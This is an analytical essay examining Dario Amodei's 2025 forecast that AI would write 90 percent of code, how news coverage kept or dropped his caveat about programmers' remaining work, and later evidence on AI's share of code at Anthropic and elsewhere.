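# Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code, and his caveat about who decides what to build

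## What Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In the same answer he said programmers would still have to specify what to build, but that AI would eventually take over that work too. Fortune (2025) reported both points three days later, though not every account included them. People still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

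Amodei spoke on the evening of 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Michael Froman, the Council's president, interviewed him for about half an hour and then took questions from an audience of about 150 people in the hall and 350 online. Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which other companies build into their programming tools, so he was partly forecasting the progress of his own company's products.

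Amodei made the code forecast as part of an argument about jobs, in answer to a question from Froman. After a joke about how soon AI would replace the head of a think tank, Froman asked where Amodei stood between two pictures of the future. In one, people can do far more than they can now. In the other, "everyone's going to be sitting on their sofa collecting UBI" (universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody). Amodei expected "a really complicated mix of those two things", depending on policy, and then talked for a while about curing diseases. When he returned to the subject of work, he admitted to "a fair amount of concern" and used programming as his example because AI was making some of its fastest progress there.

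The best source for Amodei's exact wording is the Council's own transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), which is marked as uncorrected. An unofficial version from The Singju Post (2025) mixes up the speakers in this part of the conversation, attributing Froman's question about the sofa to Amodei and Amodei's remark that the technology might stall to Froman.

### The answer, clause by clause

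Amodei's forecast had two dated claims. He said of a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" that "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which means between 10 June and 10 September 2025, counting from the day of the event. He said more weakly that in twelve months, so by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". Events can prove the first claim wrong because "I think" expresses an expectation. The second only raises a possibility, so it would not be false if that world failed to arrive, and a fair test has to measure how close AI came to writing essentially all of the code.

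Amodei did not say whose code he meant or what counts as code, and the fraction that AI writes (the code share) depends heavily on both. Programmers write many small scripts that they run once and throw away. Other code ends up in a shared codebase, usually after a programmer submits the change for colleagues to review (a pull request) and somebody accepts it. Code that has been accepted this way is called merged code. AI could easily write nearly all of the throwaway scripts and much less of the merged code. Amodei may also have meant all the code in the world, the software industry's code, or only Anthropic's. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* assumes he meant Anthropic's, and calls that the charitable reading.

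Then came the caveat, which opens with "But the programmer still needs to specify". Amodei left five things to the programmer, most of them phrased as questions:

- the conditions of the work
- the overall app that the programmer is trying to make
- the overall design
- how the new code fits with code that other people have already written
- some common sense about whether a design is secure or insecure

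The remaining tasks differ in kind. Specifying the app and the conditions is part of deciding what to build, whereas judging security means checking a design that may already exist and that an AI system may have proposed. Amodei was speaking aloud and almost certainly didn't mean the list to be complete. It omits testing and working out what users want. End-to-end software engineering, the whole job including design, setup, testing and documentation, is therefore wider than writing code plus these five tasks. Amodei has since made that distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He wrote that AI already produced all or almost all of the code for some engineers, and treated doing the engineer's entire task "end to end" as a further step that might come soon.

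Amodei said that as long as there are "small pieces" that a human must do and "the AI isn't good at", "human productivity will actually be enhanced". The programmer would still specify what to build. But he thought that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", until AI can do everything that humans can, and that this would happen "in every industry".

Amodei gave dates only for his two claims about writing code. He said the gain in productivity would last "as long as" human programmers still had small pieces of the work to do. AI would "eventually" take over those pieces and "eventually" match humans at everything, and he gave no time for the extension to every industry. He had been more specific in November 2024, four months earlier, when he said that humans would keep "a huge role" in programming in the near term and perhaps the medium term, which he put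 at two, three or four years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

Earlier that evening, before Froman raised jobs, Amodei said he had "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence" in a broader forecast that within two to four years there would be models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields". He gave no probability for the 90 percent claim or the twelve-month claim. The broader forecast has some bearing on the second half of his caveat, because he described those future models as able to do "any remote work that humans do", and people can decide remotely what an app should do. Anyone who accepted that forecast would expect AI to be able to do the remaining human tasks by about 2029. Amodei did not draw that connection in his answer.

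### Comparative advantage, or a bottleneck

Amodei introduced the example by calling comparative advantage, a term from the economics of trade, "a very powerful tool". A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less to make it than other producers do, even if another producer is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 short pieces of code or draw up 10 designs, while a person can write 2 pieces of code or draw up 1 design. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up 10 pieces of code for each design, while the person gives up only 2. Total output is therefore highest if the person does designs, provided the AI system's hours are scarce.

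Amodei went on to describe a bottleneck rather than comparative advantage. In his account, humans keep the small pieces because "the AI isn't good at" them, which is an ordinary advantage. The code may take seconds, but nobody can ship the app until a person has decided what it is and whether it is safe. The work that only humans can do therefore limits output, and human effort becomes more valuable because so much depends on it. The corresponding rule in computing is Amdahl's law, by which the slowest component of a system limits the speed of the whole. Amodei was using that name by May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

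The difference matters most if AI becomes better than people at everything. Comparative advantage gives a reason why people would still have work in that case, but the bottleneck argument doesn't, because no bottleneck is left. Amodei told Fridman that once AI is better at everything "that logic won't apply", which is true of the bottleneck argument but dismisses comparative advantage too quickly. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had called both arguments comparative advantage. He argued there that if AI is better at only 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to employ almost everyone, and that even if AI were better at everything, some human work would survive as long as AI stayed expensive at some tasks. In the 2026 essay he treated comparative advantage separately and gave reasons for not relying on it. If AI systems are thousands of times more productive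 than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with a human could wipe out the gain from the trade, and the wages on offer might be very low.

Amodei expects AI to take over the remaining islands of human work, even though older machines often left gaps that lasted. His example is a machine that makes widgets but needs somebody to load the raw material. Even if loading takes only 1 percent of the old effort, the workers can load for 100 times as many widgets and stay busy. He argues that AI is different because its makers look for the gaps. They measure what each model does badly, collect tasks of that kind and train the next model on them. Programming suits this especially well, as he explained to Fridman, because a model can write code, run it, look at the result and try again. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, are built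 around that loop. It is less obvious how the loop would work for deciding "what is the overall app you're trying to make", because no test run can show that the answer was wrong.

AI could also take over an island before it can do that work well. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps and let firms give AI several adjoining steps, a "chain". They show that firms may then not assign steps by comparative advantage, presumably because passing work back and forth takes time and effort. If AI does the steps before and after fitting new code to old, a firm may let it do that step too, accepting a somewhat worse result to avoid stopping for a person.

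### A worked illustration

How much faster the whole job gets done depends heavily on the remaining tasks, as an example with invented numbers shows. An engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them writing code. (Half is a round figure, though Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has estimated that typing code took up about half of his own day.) The speed-up for the whole job is 40 divided by the hours the engineer still has to work to produce the same output.

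| What AI takes over | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the hours spent writing code | 22 | 1.8 |
| All of the hours spent writing code | 20 | 2 |
| All of those, and 15 of the other 20 hours | 5 | 8 |
| Everything | 0 | no human limit |

Going from 90 percent of the code to all of it raises the speed-up only from 1.8 to 2. The other 20 hours of work remain, so no improvement in writing code can raise it further. If AI then takes over three quarters of that other work, the speed-up quadruples. In the last row, no engineer hours are left to divide by, so the speed-up can't be calculated. Output no longer depends on the engineer's hours, and the human contribution, which had grown more valuable with every row, ends.

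The illustration overstates the time AI saves by treating 90 percent of the code as 90 percent of the coding hours. AI probably writes the easy code first, and somebody has to read what it wrote. If checking adds 4 hours a week to the first row, 26 hours remain and the speed-up is about 1.5.

It also shows why 90 percent of the code is very different from 90 percent of the job. In May 2026, at an Anthropic event on financial services, Amodei talked about the job. He said that if "you automate 90% of the job", people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and "kind of 10xs their productivity". The arithmetic is right, because cutting 40 hours of work to 4 is a tenfold speed-up. But his claim at the Council was about code, and for this engineer 90 percent of the code is only 45 percent of the job.

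### What higher productivity leaves open

The number of engineers employed will also depend on how much more software people want once it is cheaper to make. Suppose that 100 engineers meet the demand for software today, and that each becomes 1.8 times as productive. If demand doubles, the work needs about 110 engineers, or 10 percent more. If demand rises by 30 percent, it needs about 72, or 28 percent fewer. To keep all 100 in work, demand has to grow by the same factor as productivity. That seems possible at a factor of 1.8, but an eightfold speed-up would require demand for eight times as much software. Each remaining human task that AI takes over therefore makes it harder for demand to keep up.

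Optimists cite the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for steam power as it got cheaper. Amodei also cited the paradox in May 2026, but said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might disrupt the economy before it could adjust. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei also said companies can choose between doing the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with the same resources.

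In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans responds to Amodei's line from the same event about automating 90 percent of a job and leaving people the other 10 percent. His response applies equally well to the Council statement. Besides demand, he considers the nature of the remaining work. Where one weak part spoils the whole, an engineer with spare hours may use them to do the critical part better, so some of the gain is in quality. Security is a plausible example, since one insecure design can ruin an otherwise good product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that labour income can rise under partial automation because automation raises the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. But pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, Gans points out that if the less expert tasks are automated first, the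 people who can do the rest may earn more while fewer people qualify. Amodei's five remaining tasks look much more like a senior engineer's work than a beginner's.

Amodei's 90 percent figure was a share of code, not of programming jobs. He expected programmers to get more done while AI was producing that share, but he did not say they would keep their jobs. The only percentage of jobs in his answer was part of a hypothetical. He thought it would be especially divisive if AI suddenly took a random 50 percent of all jobs and left the rest alone. He separately warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In November 2024 he had told Fridman that "programming as a job will not change" for at least the next few years, but he did not repeat that assurance to Froman.

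## How the caveat was reported, shortened and dropped

Amodei gave the caveat straight after the twelve-month claim, so whether readers heard of it depended largely on where a reporter stopped quoting him. Two of the first reports, in Fortune and Entrepreneur, included both the forecast and the caveat. The common complaint that the press left the caveat out is mostly true of the articles that looked back on the forecast months later.

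### The first reports

Fore (2025) covered the event for Fortune on 13 March, three days later, in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*. The body of the article keeps the "may", explains that programmers will still have to set conditions and goals, and quotes Amodei on the "little islands" that AI will pick off. But Fore wrote that AI "may soon" do this work too, whereas Amodei had said "eventually" and given no date. Fore also changed "the code" in Amodei's 90 percent forecast to "all the code produced".

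Readers who saw only the photo caption and the summary above the article would have found a stronger forecast and no caveat. According to the caption, Amodei says AI will be writing all code by "this time next year". In the summary, tech leaders warn that AI will be doing all new coding and programming "within months".

Shibu (2025), in *'I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.'*, reported the caveat better in Entrepreneur the next day, including both halves in the article and its summary. The "may" appears in a direct quotation, but the summary and the paraphrase state that AI will write all the code within a year. Shibu also asked how much of an engineer's job is coding and, using developers' estimates on Reddit, answered about half or more. Reddit is weak evidence, but the question helps readers see that an engineer's job involves more than writing code.

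The eWeek version is much further from the transcript. In *AI vs. Developer Jobs*, Ticong (2025) wrote that Amodei expected AI to "completely take over within a year" and to eliminate junior developer roles. Ticong also wrote that Amodei cited the programming tools Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as evidence that developers will soon only supervise AI-written code. Amodei's answer to Froman mentions neither the tools nor junior developers. Supervising AI's code resembles the first half of the caveat, but Ticong omits the second half.

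Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI will write 90% of code* quotes the two dated claims and embeds a Reddit post about them, but leaves out the rest of Amodei's answer. It also misquotes him slightly. In the transcript, he says Anthropic is "finding" that a world where AI writes 90 percent of code is not far off, and that he thinks it will arrive in "three to six months". Windows Central has him finding that "we're 3 to 6 months from a world" like that, which makes his guess about the date part of the finding. According to the headline, AI will be "automating software development within a year", but Amodei's twelve-month claim was only about code.

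### Krishna's reply

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, disagreed the day after Amodei spoke, telling an audience at the SXSW festival that AI would write "more like 20-30% of the code", Fore reported. He argued that automated programming made sense for some simple uses, but that there were just as many complicated ones where it didn't. Fore also notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI already wrote more than 25 percent of the company's new code.

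Krishna disputed Amodei's number, but his view of programmers' work was close to the first half of Amodei's caveat. He thought AI would make programmers much more productive, and that the most productive company would gain market share and could then offer more products. Amodei had also said that productivity would rise while people still had parts of the work to do. Ticong left out Amodei's remark about productivity, which made the two men look like clear opposites, with Amodei predicting replacement and Krishna predicting assistance.

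Krishna and Amodei may well disagree about the second half of the caveat. TechSpot reports that Krishna expected AI's role in more complex programming to remain minimal, whereas Amodei expected AI to eventually take over everything. But the reports don't show Krishna responding to that part of Amodei's statement. TechSpot also gave Amodei's forecast as "up to 90 percent", which makes the figure he expected a maximum.

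### When the deadlines came

Journalists next wrote about whether the forecast had come true. In early September 2025 The Information ran a column by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew titled *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. They had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. The column's opening describes the forecast as AI writing 90 percent of "all code" in three to six months, without the twelve-month claim or the caveat. Palazzolo and Drew wrote that more than six months had passed, but they were writing in the week of the Google antitrust ruling of 2 September, and the six months did not end until 10 September.

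ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, which reviews the forecast after six months, quotes both dated claims, including the word "may", but stops just before the caveat. It then discusses developers' fears of becoming obsolete, where the caveat would have been most useful to readers. ITPro also describes the forecast as covering code "previously churned out by software developers". That is different from all code, since AI can write code that nobody would otherwise have written.

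NPR's October 2025 story, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (Michigan Public, 2025), quotes only Amodei's 90 percent claim and presents the first half of his caveat as an objection from other people. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher and open-source developer, found it plausible that AI could write a high percentage of code. "However", he thought the work would need "the same or even more humans", because an engineer's job is to deliver systems that solve problems rather than to type. Boris Cherny, who works for Amodei as the head of Claude Code, said that an engineer should review every line and that "in the end, it's a human that's doing the work". A listener would reasonably have concluded that Amodei had overlooked a point that even his own staff accepted, but he had made a very similar one in the sentence after the forecast.

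Willison and Amodei may still disagree about how long engineers will be needed. According to NPR, Willison thinks AI cannot do the higher-level problem solving that engineers do. Amodei agreed that AI wasn't yet good at some of that work but expected it to learn. The story left out both halves of his caveat, so it could not show this possible disagreement.

John Gruber returned to the forecast a year after he first read it, in *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on his blog, Daring Fireball. He quotes Business Insider's report of the two dated claims, accepts that the 90 percent figure may well be right by now, and calls the remarks "facile". His main complaint is that Amodei missed all the new software that AI makes possible. Gruber didn't quote the part of Amodei's answer about higher productivity, which partly addresses this complaint, though Amodei said nothing specific about new kinds of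 software.

The table compares what each article attributes to Amodei, leaving aside headlines, captions and summaries.

| Report | "May" in the twelve-month claim | First half of the caveat | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fore, Fortune, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but "soon" |
| Ticong, eWeek, March 2025 | No | Only as supervision | No |
| Shibu, Entrepreneur, March 2025 | In the quotation only | Yes | Yes |
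| Windows Central | Yes | No | No |
| The Information, September 2025 (opening) | No twelve-month claim | No | No |
| ITPro, six-month review | Yes | No | No |
| Michigan Public (NPR), October 2025 | No twelve-month claim | No, others say it | No |
| Daring Fireball, March 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Articles kept Amodei's "may" much more often than his caveat. Five of the six that reported the twelve-month claim included the word somewhere in the text, probably because it is in the sentence everybody wanted to quote, while the caveat starts one sentence later.

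Copying from other outlets probably made this worse. Shibu, ITPro and Gruber all credit Business Insider rather than the Council's transcript. In the passage Gruber reproduces, Business Insider opens by saying that AI, "and not software developers", could be writing all the code in a year, then quotes the two dated claims. A writer who read only that passage would not have known that a caveat followed. But Shibu also credited Business Insider and reported both halves of the caveat, so other writers could have found it, either further down in the Business Insider article or elsewhere.

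### How the cuts change the meaning

If a report leaves out the whole caveat, the forecast sounds like the end of programming within a year. Most people think programmers' job is to write code, so if AI writes all of it, programmers seem to have nothing left to do. Ticong's "completely take over" and the Windows Central headline both imply this. Amodei's answer contradicts it by listing work that would remain after AI was writing essentially all of the code.

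Keeping only the first half of the caveat has the opposite effect, because it then sounds like a lasting assurance that programmers will be needed. Coverage of Amodei's October 2025 discussion of the forecast with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, at the company's Dreamforce conference, shows how this can happen. CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025* describes him as speaking against "100% AI adoption" and reiterating that humans are still valuable to the workforce. Yet a month earlier he had said the government might need to support white-collar workers whom AI displaced within one to five years (Axios, 2025). He thought people were valuable for now, a limit expressed in the second half of the caveat.

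### Amodei's own retellings

Amodei has retold the forecast at least three times, and he shortened it too. Redwood Research quotes him as saying in September 2025 that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that he had said something like this three or six months earlier, and that people thought it was "falsified because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

The Information and ITPro both looked at how much code AI was writing, not how many engineers had lost their jobs, and concluded that it was far less than 90 percent. The caveat would not have changed their verdict, because it concerns the work that remains once AI is writing the code. Amodei had also narrowed the claim from "the code" to the code at Anthropic, which makes a large difference to whether it came true.

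Anthropic also contributed to the confusion between code and jobs. In the same month, Axios reported Amodei saying that AI was displacing human workers faster, and that this was already happening at Anthropic, where Claude wrote the "vast majority" of the code for its own future versions. It isn't clear whether Amodei or Axios connected the two, but whoever did was using Claude's share of the code as evidence of displacement, which is the inference Amodei says people should not have drawn.

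In his later talk with Benioff, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei replied "on many teams", adding that it was not uniform. The coverage dropped most of that qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams", and The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) applied the figure to the whole company.

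Amodei said that if Claude writes 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and possibly more, because each can achieve more. This strengthened the first half of his caveat. In March he had said that programmers would be more productive, which could still mean that companies needed fewer of them. Now he said that companies would usually need at least as many. No report of the talk mentions him adding that AI would eventually do the rest, so the reassuring version came partly from Amodei himself.

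Amodei also said that engineers could become "10 times more productive" by concentrating on the last 10 percent, whether that meant editing, writing the hardest parts or supervising a group of AI models. This encouraged people to treat 90 percent of the code as 90 percent of the job, a mistake he complained about a few months later.

The complaint came in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, after Amodei had made a new forecast at Davos that Fortune (2026) reported. Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pointed out that the share of lines AI writes says little about productivity. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, already write all the lines in a sense. Amodei agreed. He said he had made a series of predictions about software engineering and that people had "repeatedly misunderstood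 them". The 90 percent claim had come true "at least at some places", but it was "a very weak criterion", and people had taken him to mean that companies would not need 90 percent of their engineers. He then set out a scale:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the code.
2. AI writes 100 percent of the code.
3. AI does 90 percent of the tasks in end-to-end software engineering, including compiling, setting up clusters and environments, testing features and writing memos.
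4. AI does 100 percent of today's software engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

Amodei said engineers would still have jobs even at the fourth step, because they could move to new, higher-level work such as managing. But he expected the fifth step to happen too, and thought the industry was moving through the scale "super fast".

Amodei called the move from 90 to 100 percent of the code a big difference in productivity. The size of the difference depends on how much time the last tenth takes. If an engineer works 40 hours, 20 of them on code, and the hardest 10 percent of the code takes 10 hours, then having AI write the other 90 percent leaves 30 hours of work, a speed-up of about 1.3. Having AI write all of the code leaves 20 hours, a speed-up of 2. If the last tenth took only a tenth of the coding time, the gain from automating it would be much smaller.

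The scale is the clearest account Amodei has given of how his claims fit together, and it roughly restores both halves of the caveat. Engineers keep a role after AI writes all the code, and later most of the demand for them goes away. But it leaves unclear where deciding what to build belongs. Shortly before, Patel had suggested that writing long memos about a grand vision was part of being a software engineer. Amodei replied that this was the company's job, not the engineer's, although he counted design documents as engineering. By that definition, AI could reach the fourth step while people were still choosing the overall app, a decision he had assigned to the programmer in March.

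Amodei introduced the scale by repeating only the 90 percent claim, which he dated to "about eight or nine months ago". It was nearer eleven, probably a slip, but his dating would move the end of the six months from September to about the end of 2025, which makes the forecast look better. He mentioned neither the twelve-month claim nor the caveat, even though the caveat was his best evidence, because it showed that he had told Froman in the very next sentence what programmers would still have to do.

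### Who dropped the caveat

The writers who cut Amodei's answer short in March 2025 are mostly to blame for the missing caveat. He stated it plainly, right next to the forecast. Because he was answering a question about jobs, reporters naturally treated the forecast as news about jobs, which gave them more reason to include what he said about programmers' work.

Amodei bears more of the blame for what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, doesn't think the October confusion was really the journalists' fault, because Amodei said "absolutely true" and never clearly corrected it. Greenblatt also thinks people often misinterpret Amodei, citing the dropped "may" as an example. Both judgments seem right. The journalists could have printed "not uniformly", but Amodei could have given a figure for the whole company when Benioff asked him for one.

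The claim that the coverage dropped the caveat is therefore false for Fortune and Entrepreneur, which reported all of it within four days. It is mostly true for eWeek and entirely true for Windows Central. It is also true for ITPro, NPR and Daring Fireball, which each returned to the forecast after at least six months and left out both halves of the caveat. These eight articles, all in English and mostly from business and technology outlets, are too small and narrow a sample to establish how often other coverage left it out.

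## Whether AI came to write 90 percent of the code

The deadline for Amodei's 90 percent claim was 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the deadline for his twelve-month claim was 10 March 2026. Whether the claims came true depends partly on whose code he meant.

### Anthropic's code or everyone's

Amodei's forecast is more naturally read as being about all code than about Anthropic's alone. Readers have argued about what he implied by introducing it with the words "what we are finding". "We" probably means Anthropic, in which case he was generalising from what the company saw in its own work, but he could do that and still be making a forecast about all code. He went on to describe a "world" in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, and he was answering a question about what everybody will do for a living, for which one company's codebase would be an odd example.

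In his assessment for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, Ryan Greenblatt applied the forecast to Anthropic alone, which is the more charitable reading. He thought it would also be reasonable to apply it to all professional software engineering, in which case it "looks substantially worse". Amodei later said the claim had come true "at least at some places", which is too vague to score because a single team could make it true.

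### Greenblatt's assessment in October 2025

Greenblatt wrote a little over seven months after the Council event. He counted the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what reaches the company's shared codebases. He left out code that models produce during training, synthetic training data, and probably one-off scripts that nobody merges. But he did count merged code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as web pages for viewing experiment results. Including it favours Amodei's forecast, because AI can raise its share without taking over any code that people were writing.

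On this definition, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of Anthropic's code, with a minority of teams at around 90 percent. If the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, though hard to measure. He doubted that most people would understand Amodei's claim that way.

The evidence behind the 50 percent estimate is thin. Besides Amodei's public remarks, Greenblatt relied on private discussions with Anthropic employees, which nobody else can check. The employees didn't all agree, and one had claimed at The Curve, an AI conference, that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code. Greenblatt came to regard that claim as "straightforwardly false". His estimate does fit the figures Anthropic published later, in which Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February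 2025 to above 80 percent in May 2026.

Amodei never attached a probability to the forecast, so Greenblatt estimated one. He took "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half, and inferred that Amodei saw roughly a 65 percent chance of the forecast coming true within six months. If so, Amodei allowed about a one in three chance of missing, and a single miss is weak evidence about his judgment. Greenblatt himself expected AI to take 9 to 15 months, reaching 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026.

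Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the rival did. If Amodei gave a 35 percent chance of missing the six-month deadline, Greenblatt would have needed to give a little over 70 percent.

Greenblatt was bothered less by the wrong forecast than by Amodei's failure to admit it was wrong. He pointed out that Amodei has an incentive to imply both that his forecast was right and that AI is progressing fast. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even on a question as simple as how much of Anthropic's code AI writes. He wanted Anthropic to publish the figure officially and explain how it had measured it. He worried more that the company would be just as slow to admit an error if its expectation of powerful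 AI by early 2027 proved wrong, even though its plans for avoiding a catastrophe depend partly on people trusting what it says. But he thought that anyone who looked carefully at the whole exchange with Benioff could have got nearly the right idea, and he praised Amodei for making forecasts at all.

### Anthropic's later figures

The next company-wide figures, from January 2026, conflicted. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny put the AI-generated share of Anthropic's code at "pretty much 100%", whereas a company spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent. Cherny may have been generalising from his own work. He had written no code by hand for more than two months, and had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. Neither he nor the spokesperson explained what they were counting.

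Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, finally gave a figure and defined what it measured. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that the company merged. The true share was probably higher, because Anthropic's method of tracing lines to Claude has gaps and because the rest includes code generated by other software. A footnote explains that when the company's leaders spoke of 90 percent or more, they were including scripts and experimental code. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction between merged code and this broader count eight months earlier.

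According to the amended prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. This is the newest figure, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covered it in November. Companies can face legal liability for misstatements in a prospectus, so the figure deserves more trust than a remark made on stage, although "contributions" may not mean exactly the same as merged lines of code.

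| Date | AI's share at Anthropic | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50 percent | Merged lines, outside estimate | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90 percent | Not stated | Nolan |
| May 2026 | Over 80 percent | Merged lines | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90 percent | Code contributions | Europa Press |

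Claude's share of merged code therefore probably passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. It may have done so somewhat earlier, given how conservative the May figure is. Greenblatt's estimate of 9 to 15 months was a much better guess, though even that may have been slightly too early.

Still, going from a few percent to about half in eight months is very fast. When Amodei spoke, Claude Code had been out for only a few weeks, and hardly any of Anthropic's merged code came from AI. He correctly predicted that a steep rise was about to begin but underestimated how long it would take.

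### Code outside Anthropic

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models were writing or co-writing about the same share of its code as Claude was writing at Anthropic, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Co-writing is a looser standard, since it includes code that a person partly wrote.

Other software companies reported much lower shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30 percent of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Google had reported in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25 percent of its new code. To reach 90 percent by 10 September, Microsoft would have had to triple its share in about five months, and there is no sign that it did.

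A study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29 percent of the functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python that US programmers put on GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is developed. The share was smaller in other countries. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions. The study came out in January 2026, as Nolan noted, but its data run only to about the end of 2024, before Amodei made his forecast. It is therefore good evidence of the starting point for programmers in general, but not of how much of their code AI was writing by September 2025.

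Activity on GitHub, where programmers save their work in batches called commits, gives a rough idea of how much code AI came to write. Anthropic reported that GitHub had about one billion commits in the whole of 2025, or 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. If people were still making 19 million of those and AI made all the rest, AI's share would be 93 percent. The true share could be quite different, because more people may have taken up programming, ordinary automated tools also make commits, and one commit can hold a single line or thousands. Still, it is plausible that AI was writing 90 percent of all new code by mid-2026, so John Gruber's guess on Daring Fireball that AI may well have reached 90 percent by March 2026 looks reasonable. But most of the growth in commits came after 2025, too late for Amodei's September deadline.

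### Why code share is a weak measure

As Gruber pointed out, much of this code "simply would not have been written at all before". Suppose that people write 100 lines of code, and AI adds 900 lines for new apps and tools that nobody would have paid a programmer to write. AI's share is 90 percent, but it hasn't replaced any of the code people write. Suppose instead that AI takes over 90 of the original 100 lines and adds nothing. Its share is again 90 percent, but people now write only 10 lines. AI's share of the code therefore doesn't show how much of programmers' work it has replaced.

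Anthropic's figures show signs of both. An Anthropic staff survey found that 27 percent of the work people did with Claude's help was work they would not otherwise have done. The total amount of code has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the prospectus gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level.

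If engineers wrote as much by hand in mid-2026 as in 2024, their lines would make up 12.5 percent of the second-quarter total and only about 2 percent of the third-quarter total. They probably wrote less, since people like Cherny had stopped writing code by hand. So by the autumn of 2026 AI may well have been writing "essentially all" of Anthropic's code, with automatically generated code and gaps in the tracing accounting for most of the remainder. That would have happened largely because AI added so much code, as Gruber argued, and would have been true even if engineers had written as much by hand as before.

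A high share of AI-written code is also little indication of who is in charge of the work. In September 2026, when Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code contributions, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### Eight times the code, about twice the progress

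Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers at Anthropic would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because much of the code AI adds has little value. But when Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, and calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

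The jump from eight times to 45 times strengthens that warning. Part of the jump may come from comparing a typical engineer with an average, which a few people running many coding agents can raise. But engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive over one summer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that output per person did rise as staff adopted AI tools, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

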